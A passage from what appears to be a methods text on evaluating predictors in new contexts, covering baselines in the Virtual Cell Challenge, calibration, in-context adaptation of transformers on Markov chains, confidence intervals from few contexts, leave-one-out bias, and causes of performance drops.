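A weak baseline can make a model look good, even if nobody chose it for that reason, so the strongest simple baseline is the one to report. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined the linear model used as a baseline for scGPT, a foundation model, by its developers. This linear model appears to have predicted no change for any gene that was new to it. Even "the mean" can refer to several predictors. *PerturbDiff* (2026) compares averages over all cells, each cell type, each experimental batch and each kind of intervention, and the average for each intervention did best.

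The choice of score also affects whether a model appears to generalise. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, three of them simple baselines, on cell lines and donors absent from training. It compared held-out cell lines picked at random with others picked for being unlike the training lines. On the unlike lines, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 3% lower, and the squared error was slightly better. But the overlap between the predicted and measured sets of the 50 most affected genes was 21% lower. On the donors, every model had a correlation above 0.9, while the overlap was only about 0.35. The overlap matters much more to a biologist deciding which genes to study next.

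The largest test of this kind so far is the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, organised by the Arc Institute (2026, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*). Teams had to make predictions in six cell lines that none of them had seen with any gene suppressed. Three lines were used for a public leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Teams received measurements of untreated cells and a list of 300 genes for each line. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring, which averages six measures, each on a scale like $s$ above. Predicting the average response for every gene scores 0, and using one half of the real cells to predict the other half scores 1, the top of the scale. That top score is probably a harder standard than a within-context reference, since even a model trained on the same cell line would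 have difficulty matching a repeat of the experiment.

On the leaderboard, 540 of the 1,458 teams scored below 0, although some of those entries may have been experiments, because the board kept only each team's latest submission. The median score was 0.071. An early entry by Wang and colleagues that averaged the responses measured in related public cell lines scored 0.108, which would have placed it above 59% of the teams. The best team scored 0.472 on the leaderboard and 0.440 on the final three cell lines. The best systems now clearly beat simple averages on unseen cell lines, so the results from 2025 no longer describe the state of the art.

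They did so by building on the averages. 网易's Chinese news report *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) says that all five of the highest-placed teams started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new line. This approach is close to what Schreiber and colleagues had recommended six years earlier. Public data from K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes. It is less clear how much large pretrained models contribute. The runners-up, two independent researchers, used none, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes the question as undecided.

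Even the winner's 0.440 combines very different scores. It scored 0.831 for making each gene's predicted response resemble the right measured response more than the others, but only 0.064 for identifying which genes change. Scoring can also hide progress if it treats all results worse than the baseline as equal. The Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models in the previous year's contest did worse than the baseline on absolute error. Doing even worse carried no further penalty, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. The 2026 contest gave 0 to any squared error above a threshold, and every early entry by Wang and colleagues got 0 on that measure. They could not tell whether a change had helped until they began to track the raw error, and they then made their largest gain. Evaluators should keep the raw errors even if they publish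 a score with a floor.

### Separate scores for each context

A score pooled across contexts can be high even if the model can only distinguish one context from another. *Machine learning predictions surpass individual mRNAs* tests models that estimate the amount of a protein in a single cell from the cell's RNA. For several proteins, the correlation was high across all cells but poor within a cell type. If a protein is plentiful in one cell type and nearly absent in another, recognising the cell type is enough for a high overall correlation.

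Pooling examples from all contexts lets the largest context dominate the score. The remedy is to compute each score within each context and then average the results with equal weight, which measures how the model does in a typical context. Bhagia and colleagues sample about the same amount from each kind of text within a source, usually around 100,000 tokens, so that small communities are not scored on only a few documents.

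Common symbols can dominate a score in the same way. Bhagia and colleagues also averaged the log probability separately for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and found that larger models predicted some entries worse than smaller models did, even though loss fell on almost every kind of text. A model of a hospital's event log could likewise improve its average score by predicting routine events better while getting worse at the rare ones that matter.

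### Calibration and decision thresholds

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. To check this, one sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability and compares each bin with what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean prediction}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. This is the expected calibration error. In the worked example, the predictor fitted to A has an error of 0 on A. On B, it gives repeats a probability of 0.9 when they happen 60% of the time, an error of 0.30.

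Calibration also needs a separate check in each context. The predictor fitted to the pool always gives repeats a probability of 0.75, and 75% of the symbols in the pool repeat, so it is perfectly calibrated on a random split. But its probability is 15 points too low on A and 15 points too high on B, and the errors cancel in the pool. Good calibration is also not enough on its own, since a forecaster who gives the same 20% chance of rain every day may be calibrated and still be useless. Log loss penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts.

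Models that predict quantities can similarly get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Mao and colleagues tested this with drugs new to the models, in familiar cell lines. Two models predicted the direction correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted changes were, on average, less than 30% of the measured size. A simple additive baseline came closest to the right size but was right about the direction only 49% of the time.

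Miscalibration matters most when someone acts on the predictions. Suppose that a change of symbol in the worked example means that a machine has developed a fault. An inspection costs 1 and an unnoticed fault costs 5, so inspecting lowers the expected cost whenever the probability of a change is above 0.2. The predictor fitted to A always gives a change a probability of 0.1, so someone relying on it would never inspect. That is the right policy on A, where it costs 0.5 per step on average. On B, where 40% of symbols are changes, never inspecting costs 2 per step and always inspecting would cost 1, even though the predictor is as accurate on B as any other.

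Thresholds can also fail when only the share of positive cases changes. Take a classifier that catches 90% of abnormal heart recordings and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. At a hospital where 20% of recordings are abnormal, 1,000 recordings produce 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones. At a screening clinic where 2% are abnormal, they produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so most alarms are wrong. AUC is the same in both places because it does not depend on the share of positives or the threshold.

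If abnormal recordings look alike in both places, and so do normal ones, a simple correction restores the probabilities:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of a positive in the new context}}{\text{odds of a positive in training}}.$$

A recording that the hospital's model rates at 50% would get about 7.5% at the clinic. In practice the false alarm rate often changes too, as it did between sources in *MaliciousSkillBench*. Evaluators should therefore choose the threshold, like any other setting, using only the training contexts, and report the false alarms and missed cases it produces in each new context.

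Recalibration uses some labelled data from the new context to adjust the model's stated probabilities without retraining the rest of it. In the worked example, the predictor's only mistake on B is its repeat rate, so recalibration can remove nearly all of the excess loss of 0.449. Estimating the rate from $n$ symbols from B typically leaves an excess of about $1/(2n\ln 2)$ bits, or 0.007 for 100 symbols. A real model may also rank cases badly in the new context, which recalibration alone won't fix. The recalibrated score belongs in a separate column, computed on sequences that played no part in the adjustment, because the model has now been fitted to data from the test context.

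## Predictors that adapt to a new context as they read it

A sequence predictor can sometimes adjust to a new context without recalibration, because the start of a test sequence carries information about its source. A language model that has read three paragraphs of a Scottish court judgment will usually predict the fourth better than it predicted the first, although its weights have not changed. In-context adaptation is this improvement within one sequence as the model reads more of it. Machine-learning researchers usually call it in-context learning, but they use "context" to mean the text read so far, here called the prefix, rather than the court or hospital that produced it.

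The average loss over a whole sequence combines the model's loss before it has adapted to the context with its loss afterwards. Suppose one model loses 1 bit on every symbol of a 1,000-symbol sequence, while another loses 1.9 bits on each of the first 100 symbols and 0.9 on each of the rest. Both average 1 bit per symbol, but the first is better for short messages and the second for long documents.

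### Mixtures of known sources

Suppose that a predictor knows $K$ sources exactly but has to work out which of them produced the sequence. The Bayesian solution is to average the sources' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Write $P_k(x_{1:n})$ for the probability that source $k$ gives to the first $n$ symbols and $w_k$ for its prior weight. The mixture gives those symbols the probability

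$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,P_k(x_{1:n}),$$

and it predicts the next symbol with

$$\xi(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k\,P_k(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\;P_k(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The fraction is the posterior weight of source $k$, which rises or falls with every symbol.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, explain why a neural network might learn this behaviour. If each training step picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and reduces the log loss, the mixture has the lowest expected loss of any predictor. The network must also be able to represent the mixture, and training must find it. In their simulations, an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) matched the exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 symbols. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports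 that a transformer generally came closer to the Bayesian predictor with more training prompts and longer prefixes.

The price of not knowing the source is small. The sum $\xi$ is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every source $k$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 P_k(x_{1:n}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_k}.$$

With equal prior weights, the last term is $\log_2 K$. A mixture of eight sources therefore loses at most 3 bits more than a predictor given the source from the start, however long the sequence is. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the same bound for an infinite list of sources, provided that each has a positive weight.

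In the worked example on scoring, symbols repeat with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.6 in context B. Over 1,000 symbols from A, the predictor fitted to a pool of both would lose 105 bits more than necessary. A mixture of A and B starts with the same prediction, but it uses the whole prefix, and its total excess loss never exceeds 1 bit.

### A source outside the mixture

In a new context C, symbols repeat with probability only 0.2. Neither known source fits. Predicting with B's repeat rate costs

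$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.4} = 0.483$$

bits per symbol more than knowing the true rate, and predicting with A's costs 1.966. The mixture settles on B and goes on losing about 0.48 bits per symbol for ever. Its full loss is 1.205 bits per symbol, so a fair coin would do better. This is an instance of a general result. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that when the true source is missing from a finite list, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, if there is a single closest one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for much larger sets of candidates.

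After ten symbols from C, the mixture also favours B over A by odds of typically about 30,000 to 1. After ten symbols from A, a source that the mixture does include, the odds in favour of A are typically only about 10 to 1. High odds for one source are therefore no evidence that the context is familiar.

A predictor can avoid this trap by estimating the repeat rate from the prefix alone. If $r$ of the first $n$ opportunities were repeats, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives the next repeat a probability of

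$$\frac{r + \tfrac12}{n + 1}.$$

It works for any repeat rate, but it must learn the rate afresh in every sequence. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) cites the standard result that the total excess loss of the best such predictors grows with the logarithm of the sequence length $n$. Here the excess loss grows roughly as $\tfrac12\log_2 n$.

| Symbols predicted | Total excess of the mixture on A or B, in bits | Total excess of the mixture on C | Total excess of the counting rule on C |
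|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | At most 1 | 49 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | At most 1 | 484 | 4.6 |

The counting rule also loses about 4.6 bits over 1,000 symbols from A, so the mixture's built-in information about A saves less than 4 bits there. On C, the same information adds about 480 bits to the mixture's loss. Testing on a random held-out split of data from A and B would rank the mixture first by that small margin and would not reveal the large loss on C.

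### Transformers trained on Markov chains

A trained network can behave more like the mixture or more like the counting rule, depending on its training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this with small two-layer transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their training sequences came from $K$ Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of transition probabilities, drawn at random before training and then kept fixed. At every training step they generated new sequences of up to 256 symbols. They scored the networks on new sequences from the same $K$ chains, and on sequences from new chains drawn from the same distribution.

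The memorising solution to this task is the Bayesian mixture of the $K$ training chains. The generalising solution ignores those chains and counts transitions in the prefix. If the current symbol is $a$, it gives symbol $b$ a probability of

$$\frac{m_{ab} + 1}{n_a + 10},$$

where $m_{ab}$ is how often $b$ has followed $a$ so far and $n_a$ is how often any symbol has. Each solution also has a cruder version that uses only the frequencies of single symbols. The networks' predictions were almost always close to one of these four.

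When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them and did poorly on unseen chains. With more, they abruptly learned to count transitions and could predict unseen chains as well as the ideal generalising predictor. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed, and some soon generalised while others never did. Testing a model near such a threshold therefore requires several training runs.

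The generalising solution may not last. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 training chains, the networks first learned to count and later switched to memorising, which gives a lower loss on those chains. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this task, reported the switch with 128 chains. The error fell sharply on both known and unseen chains after about 600 training steps, then rose again on the unseen ones only. A random held-out split would not have shown this rise. A cross-context score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, because more training can undo the result.

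It is less clear whether enough chains make generalisation permanent. Gibson and colleagues think so, because a network of a given size can store only so many chains, but their figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when the training data were very diverse. They explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. In their account, networks learn the counting rule first because it is simpler, then shift towards the memorising solution because it fits the training data better, though the switch can take so long that it never happens in practice. A formula that blends the two solutions according to this trade-off, using three fitted constants, predicted their networks' outputs with an average rank correlation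 of 0.97 in a task about drawing balls from urns.

Larger networks do not necessarily generalise better. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it learned to count transitions, probably because it had more room to store them. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more.

Sequence length also affects the choice. Gibson and colleagues compared the ideal predictors on known chains with $K = 128$. The memorising predictor came close to its best loss after about 100 symbols, since not knowing which of the 128 chains produced a sequence adds at most 7 bits to its total loss. The counting predictor had to estimate 90 separate probabilities from the sequence itself and took about 10,000 symbols to catch up. The two solutions therefore become harder to tell apart on known chains as the sequence gets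 longer. On an unseen chain they become easier to tell apart, because the counting predictor keeps improving while the memorising one is limited to the training chains most like the new one.

Park and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. They gave the network a sequence from a new chain and calculated the transition probabilities its predictions implied. They then measured whether these probabilities were closer to those of the training chains than to those of an equally large set of random chains. If the network relies only on the prefix, the implied probabilities should be about equally close to both sets.

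The unseen chains in these studies came from the same distribution as the training chains, so they resemble a new hospital of a familiar kind. A network that counts pairs of neighbouring symbols would still miss a pattern that depends on the symbol before last. The general finding extends beyond transformers. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of chemical reactions that had to match an item to one of several examples. When the training data had few classes with little variation, accuracy was fairly high on new samples from those classes but low on new classes. Adding classes did not fix this when training data were scarce. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that test loss rose during training when there were few training tasks and fell steadily when there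 were many.

### Sequences longer than those in training

A model may adapt well over the lengths it trained on and fail beyond them. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They wanted a network that could pick up almost any computable pattern from the prefix, and trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on sequences of 256 symbols. Some sequences came from random binary sources in which the number of earlier symbols that affect the next one varies. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came at least close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The transformers also led on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but again only at the trained length.

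In a cross-context test from the same work, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random computer programs, then scored them on the algorithmic tasks and the binary sources. They call the transfer remarkable, but elsewhere they describe the result for transformers on the algorithmic tasks as "a small increase in accuracy".

These networks were small, so they provide little evidence about how far a current model can go past its trained length. But an evaluator can easily mistake a failure on longer sequences for a failure on a new context. If the training hospitals' recordings have 256 readings and the new hospital's have 1,024, a drop in the average score could come entirely from the last 768 readings. Scoring only the first 256 readings from the new hospital rules out the extra length as the cause.

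### Scoring by position

The remedy for a misleading average is to record the loss at each position in the sequence:

1. Choose prefix lengths that match the intended use, including a short one and a long one. For a model of hospital event logs, these might be 10 and 500 events.
2. Keep only the test sequences that are long enough for the longest prefix and the stretch to be scored after it. Otherwise the later positions represent only the long sequences, which may be a different kind of record.
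3. Give the model the same prefix length in every context, and score the same number of symbols after it.
4. Clear the model's memory between sequences, unless it will keep that memory in use.
5. Plot the average loss against position for each context, together with the loss of the within-context reference at the same positions.

A fixed prefix length prevents short documents from making a context look harder than it is. A mixture of eight known sources may lose 3 bits in total, which is 0.1 bits per symbol over a document of 30 symbols but only 0.001 over 3,000.

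A falling loss curve does not prove that the model has learned the new context. On context C, the mixture's excess loss drops from 0.96 bits per symbol to 0.48, then levels off well above the reference. Other problems, such as a network's poor use of distant symbols, can also cause a plateau, but whatever the cause, a longer prefix won't close the gap.

Some sequences change source partway through, as when a document moves to another topic. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences with such switches at unmarked points, and their LSTM adapted quickly after each switch. When switches happen at different positions in different sequences, averaging the loss by position blurs them together. If the switch points are known, it is better to plot the loss against the number of symbols since the last switch.

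Evaluators must also state whether the model may update its weights during the test. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that a suitable prompt can, in theory, make a fixed-weight model nearly optimal on a new task if the model's training covered that task. No prompt could make the mixture nearly optimal on context C, because its predicted repeat rate always lies between 0.6 and 0.9. A weight update could move the stored rate of 0.6 towards 0.2.

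A score obtained with weight updates belongs in a separate column, as a recalibrated score does. With updates, the model should predict each symbol before training on it, and the evaluator should restore the original weights before moving to the next context. Any baseline in the same column should be allowed the same updates.

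## How much a handful of contexts can prove

A predictor that does well at four new hospitals may still do badly at a fifth. For a claim about new contexts, each context counts as one observation, so a million sequences from four hospitals give a sample size of four.

### Counting contexts instead of sequences

Suppose that a predictor's average loss varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that its loss on single sequences varies around each hospital's average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $S$ randomly chosen hospitals and $n$ independent sequences from each, the standard error of the mean loss is

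$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Sn}}.$$

More sequences per hospital shrink only the second term. With $\tau = 0.1$ bits and $\sigma = 1$ bit, the formula gives:

| Hospitals | Sequences from each | Total sequences | Standard error, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.022 |

Someone who treated the million sequences as independent draws would calculate a standard error of 0.001, which is 50 times too small.

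Even a large dataset can leave much uncertainty about performance on new sources if it comes from only a few. Leinonen and colleagues collected 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set each source aside in turn, estimated performance on new sources by cross-validating on the other four, and compared the estimate with the AUC on the fifth. For one neural network, random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average. Leaving out whole sources gave an average error of only −0.006, but the errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so a single estimate could easily be off by more than 0.1. The errors varied much less for the other three models, with standard deviations between 0.026 and 0.045. These averages and standard deviations are rough because each comes from only five errors.

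The number of contexts also depends on the claim. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) used 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers, with 30 of the groups from a single paper. If each group is a context, the results support a claim about further groups, some of them from the same papers. For a claim about new papers, there are only 14 contexts. They ran the analysis both ways and got similar results, but that won't always happen.

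### Two intervals from five contexts

Suppose that a predictor's excess losses in five held-out contexts, measured against a model trained on each context's own data, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.09 bits. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.115. The 95% interval for the mean over all such contexts is

$$0.10 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.115}{\sqrt{5}}, \quad\text{or about } -0.04 \text{ to } 0.24,$$

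where 2.78 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for one further context is

$$0.10 \pm 2.78 \times 0.115 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac15}, \quad\text{or about } -0.25 \text{ to } 0.45.$$

A developer who will install the predictor in hundreds of places needs the first interval, and a hospital deciding whether to install it needs the second. With 100 contexts and the same standard deviation, the first interval would narrow to between 0.08 and 0.12. The second would still run from −0.13 to 0.33, because testing more contexts does not reduce the variation between them.

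Both intervals assume that the contexts are a random sample of those where people will use the predictor, and that excess losses are roughly normally distributed. The value of 0.30 fits the second assumption poorly. The other four contexts alone give an interval of −0.05 to 0.15 for a new context, so 0.30 is about twice the upper limit. The lower limit of −0.25 from all five contexts is also implausible, since a predictor trained elsewhere will rarely beat a well-trained local model by that much. If the logarithms of the excess losses are normally distributed instead, the interval for a new context is 0.003 to 1.4 bits. Five values are too few to show which assumption is better, and the upper limits differ by a factor of three. Dropping the outlier would be a mistake unless it turns out to be a data error, because a serious failure in one context out of five may be the test's most useful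 result.

Random sampling is often the harder assumption to defend. Hospitals that share data may have better equipment or more research staff than those that don't. Andrews and colleagues mention a set of energy conservation experiments in which the characteristics that determined which sites were chosen were correlated with the size of the effect.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) gives both kinds of interval for two medical models. One diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, and the other, QRISK2, predicts cardiovascular disease.

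| Model and contexts | Measure | Average | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for a new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis model, 12 studies | Predicted cases divided by actual cases | 1.02 | 0.79 to 1.32 | 0.38 to 2.72 |
| QRISK2, 364 general practices | AUC | 0.83 | 0.826 to 0.833 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

The thrombosis model predicts almost exactly the right number of cases on average, but in a new population it might predict well under half the right number, or nearly three times too many. Riley and colleagues used random-effects meta-analysis, which separates real differences between contexts from the noise in each context's score. The simple calculation above leaves that noise in $s$, so small test sets make contexts look more varied than they are.

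### Intervals without a normal distribution

Andrews and colleagues derive an interval that does not need normality. They train on every possible set of $r$ contexts out of $n$, score each model on every context left out, and pool the errors. If all the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, the error of a model trained on $r$ contexts and tested on a new one falls at or below the $q$ quantile of the pool with a probability of at least

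$$q \times \frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

With five contexts and models trained on one context each, the pool contains 20 errors. Even the largest is guaranteed to cover a new context only 67% of the time ($q = 1$). A 95% guarantee requires 39 contexts. For leave-one-context-out ($r = n-1$), the guarantee with five contexts is at most 17%, though the real coverage may be much higher. A transfer matrix therefore gives a stronger guarantee than leave-one-context-out, but for weaker models.

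The method can also handle new contexts from a different distribution by giving more weight to the observed contexts that resemble them. The user must then know, or at least bound, how much more common each kind of context will be in use.

### Overlapping training sets

The five results in the worked example are not quite independent. In leave-one-context-out with five contexts, any two models share three of their four training contexts, and each test context is also training data for the other four models.

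If the results have a true variance of $v$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, then the variance of their mean and the expected value of the sample variance are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{v}{K}\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = v(1-\rho).$$

The usual calculation, $s^2/K$, is therefore too small when $\rho$ is positive. One run of cross-validation provides a sample mean and a sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, $v$ and $\rho$. For this reason, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) were able to prove, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation mean is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

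A common correction, the corrected resampled t-test, assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of the data in each test fold. With five equal folds, $\rho$ is 0.2, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large and widens the interval for the mean in the example to between −0.11 and 0.31. This assumption is only a rough guide for whole contexts because it was meant for random folds. The interval for one further context is less affected, and $\rho$ cancels out if the new context's result is as correlated with the other five as they are with one another.

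Later work gets stronger results by making more assumptions. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, derive intervals that become exact as the sample grows, provided that the learning algorithm is stable. This guarantee is little help when the sample is five contexts. *Multiple-source cross-validation* (2013) proposes variance estimators specifically for splits by source.

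### What a paired test across folds shows

Many researchers ignore the dependence between folds. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that had tested whether one model outperformed another. They found that 97% had used a test that treats folds as independent. To measure the effect, they made two copies of a dataset, shuffled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so that neither model had a real advantage. A paired t-test across ten folds should have found a significant difference 5% of the time, but it found one 19% of the time. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times and entered every fold into the test, the rate rose to 77%.

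SOAK uses a paired t-test of this kind, so its p-values may be too small, including the 0.017 that Hocking and colleagues obtained for combining two collections of handwritten digits. They say they chose the test for simplicity.

A valid p-value would still support only a narrow claim. Suppose that, in ten folds of data from hospital D, a model trained elsewhere consistently does worse than one trained at D. This is good evidence that the training hospitals differ from D in a way that affects the model's performance. It doesn't show that the model will do worse than a local one at hospital E, because all ten differences come from D.

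A test of the wider claim uses one number per context. For the five excess losses above, $t = 0.10/0.051 = 1.95$, which gives a p-value of 0.12 with four degrees of freedom. A sign test counts only how many losses are above zero. All five are, which gives a two-sided p-value of $2/2^5$, or 0.0625. This is the lowest possible with five contexts, so a study that plans to use a two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs at least six.

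### The leave-one-out bias

Holding out data can also bias the score itself. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the case where each test set is one example. If $N$ examples have an average label of $\mu$, holding out example $j$ leaves a training average of

$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N-1}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 50 patients, half of them ill, by holding out one patient at a time. The share of training patients who are ill is 49.0% when the held-out patient is ill and 51.0% when the held-out patient is healthy. A model that has learned nothing useful tends to predict the training average, so it gives every ill patient a slightly lower risk than every healthy one. A single AUC computed from all 50 predictions is then 0 instead of 0.5.

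On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, leave-one-out gave logistic regression an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stray further from the training average, both scored 0.48. To correct the bias, Austin and colleagues also remove a randomly chosen training example whose label is the opposite of the held-out one, so that every training set has the same balance of labels. On 49 real datasets, each cut to at most 50 examples, this raised logistic regression's median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published medical models, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021, since a model with a strong signal depends less on the average. The bias can also affect the choice of settings, because it lowers the scores of strongly regularised models, which stay closest to the average.

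The bias shrinks with larger random folds because they have similar shares of each label, but whole contexts often have different shares. Suppose five hospitals contribute 100 recordings each, of which 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 respectively are abnormal. The training recordings are 25% abnormal when the last hospital is held out and 35% abnormal when the first is. A model that predicts only the training average has an AUC of 0.5 within every hospital, but 0.31 if the evaluator pools all 500 predictions.

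In their 2024 preprint, Austin and colleagues extend the correction to larger test sets. In its simplest form, it removes one training example with the opposite label for each test example. In the hospital example, that would discard 100 of the 400 training recordings, including 90 of the 140 abnormal ones when the first hospital is held out. Calculating the AUC within each hospital and averaging the results avoids the bias without losing any data. The correction is worth considering when pooling is unavoidable, such as when each context contains only one class. Fomin's pooled AUCs for malicious prompts may include a little of this bias, although it is usually small for classifiers that good.

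### The mean, the worst context or the full list

*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* tests a model that identifies dialysis patients with discrepancies in their medication. When each of four treatment centres was held out in turn, the AUCs were 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 (worse than guessing) and 0.773. The headline result could have been any of these, their mean of 0.66, or the AUC of 0.601 for all the predictions pooled together.

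The mean suits someone who will use a predictor in many places and cares about the total loss. It is also the least noisy of the three summaries. But it can hide a failure that matters greatly to the people in one context, and it can favour a predictor that is usually good but occasionally terrible. Suppose a second predictor has excess losses of 0.12, 0.13, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.15 in the five contexts of the worked example. Its mean is higher than the first predictor's (0.13 against 0.10), but its worst loss is lower (0.15 against 0.30).

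Andrews and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Their models predicted how much guaranteed money people would consider as good as a gamble. When the training and test data came from the same group of subjects, a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, was slightly better than cumulative prospect theory, an economic model. They then trained on one group, tested on another, and divided each error by the lowest error achieved on the test group. The middle 90% of these ratios started at 1.02 for both models but reached 2.62 for the economic model and 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest did much worse in its bad cases.

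That is a reason to report the worst context, especially where one failure could do serious harm. However, the worst score is a poor estimate of how badly a model can do. If evaluators test one fixed model on five randomly chosen contexts, the next such context has a one in six chance of being worse than all of them. The worst score also tends to get worse as evaluators add contexts. With normally distributed losses, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of 20 is 1.9 above it. Comparing models by their worst scores is therefore fair only if they were tested on the same contexts.

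The context where a model performs worst is often also a small one. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a model whose AUC was consistent across hospitals, but whose average predicted risk was far from the observed risk at one of them. That hospital accounted for most of the variation between hospitals, and the study suggests its small number of patients as a possible reason.

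With only a handful of contexts, it is best to publish the full list of scores, which fits on one line and lets readers work out the mean, the worst case or an interval for themselves. Each score should come with an interval and the number of independent sequences behind it, so that readers can tell poor performance from noise. For hundreds of contexts, Riley and colleagues suggest plotting each score against its precision or sample size. The list doesn't settle which of two predictors to choose, so evaluators who must choose should decide in advance whether to compare means or worst cases.

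## Finding the cause of a drop in performance

A predictor can do worse in a new context without having learned anything wrong. The cause matters because some remedies take much more work than others. Recalibration takes a few labelled sequences, but training a model to handle unfamiliar inputs can take another round of data collection.

### Seven possible causes

- The new context is less predictable, so any model would do worse there. In the worked example on scoring, this accounted for more than half of the raw gap.
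- Its inputs are unfamiliar, and the model has to guess from examples unlike them.
- The relation between input and outcome has changed.
- People in the new context measure or label things differently.
- The model had too little training data and learned only a rough version of a pattern that holds everywhere.
- Its probabilities are badly calibrated, although it still ranks cases well.
- It relies on a shortcut.

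Performance can drop even if the model learned something that was true wherever it trained, because the relation between inputs and outputs may be different in the new context. *An extensible deep learning framework for multi-type chromatin interaction prediction* describes a model that uses DNA sequence to predict which control regions touch which genes inside a cell. After training on K562 leukaemia cells, it had an AUC of only 0.61 on GM12878, a line of immune cells. Further training on GM12878 data raised this to 0.906, the same as for a model trained on GM12878 alone. Two human cell lines have nearly the same DNA, so the low score probably came from differences in which regions touch which genes, rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

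Differences in measurement can cause drops that look even worse but are trivial to fix. *Language as the Interface* (2026) presents a model that links the gene activity of neurons to their electrical behaviour. On data from another laboratory, the model's predictions of one property correlated negatively with the measurements, because the two laboratories' software defined that property with opposite signs. Performance can also drop because the new context is less predictable, which may have happened in the same study. Models trained on 612 human neurons kept 63% of the within-species correlation when tested on mouse neurons, while models trained on 3,654 mouse neurons kept only 47% when tested on human neurons. The study suggests that the human recordings are more variable.

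Shortcuts are harder to recognise because their effects can resemble those of other causes. In the earlier example of the humming heart monitors, normal recordings with a hum were rare in training, so the drop at the new hospital could look like the result of unfamiliar inputs.

### An order for the checks

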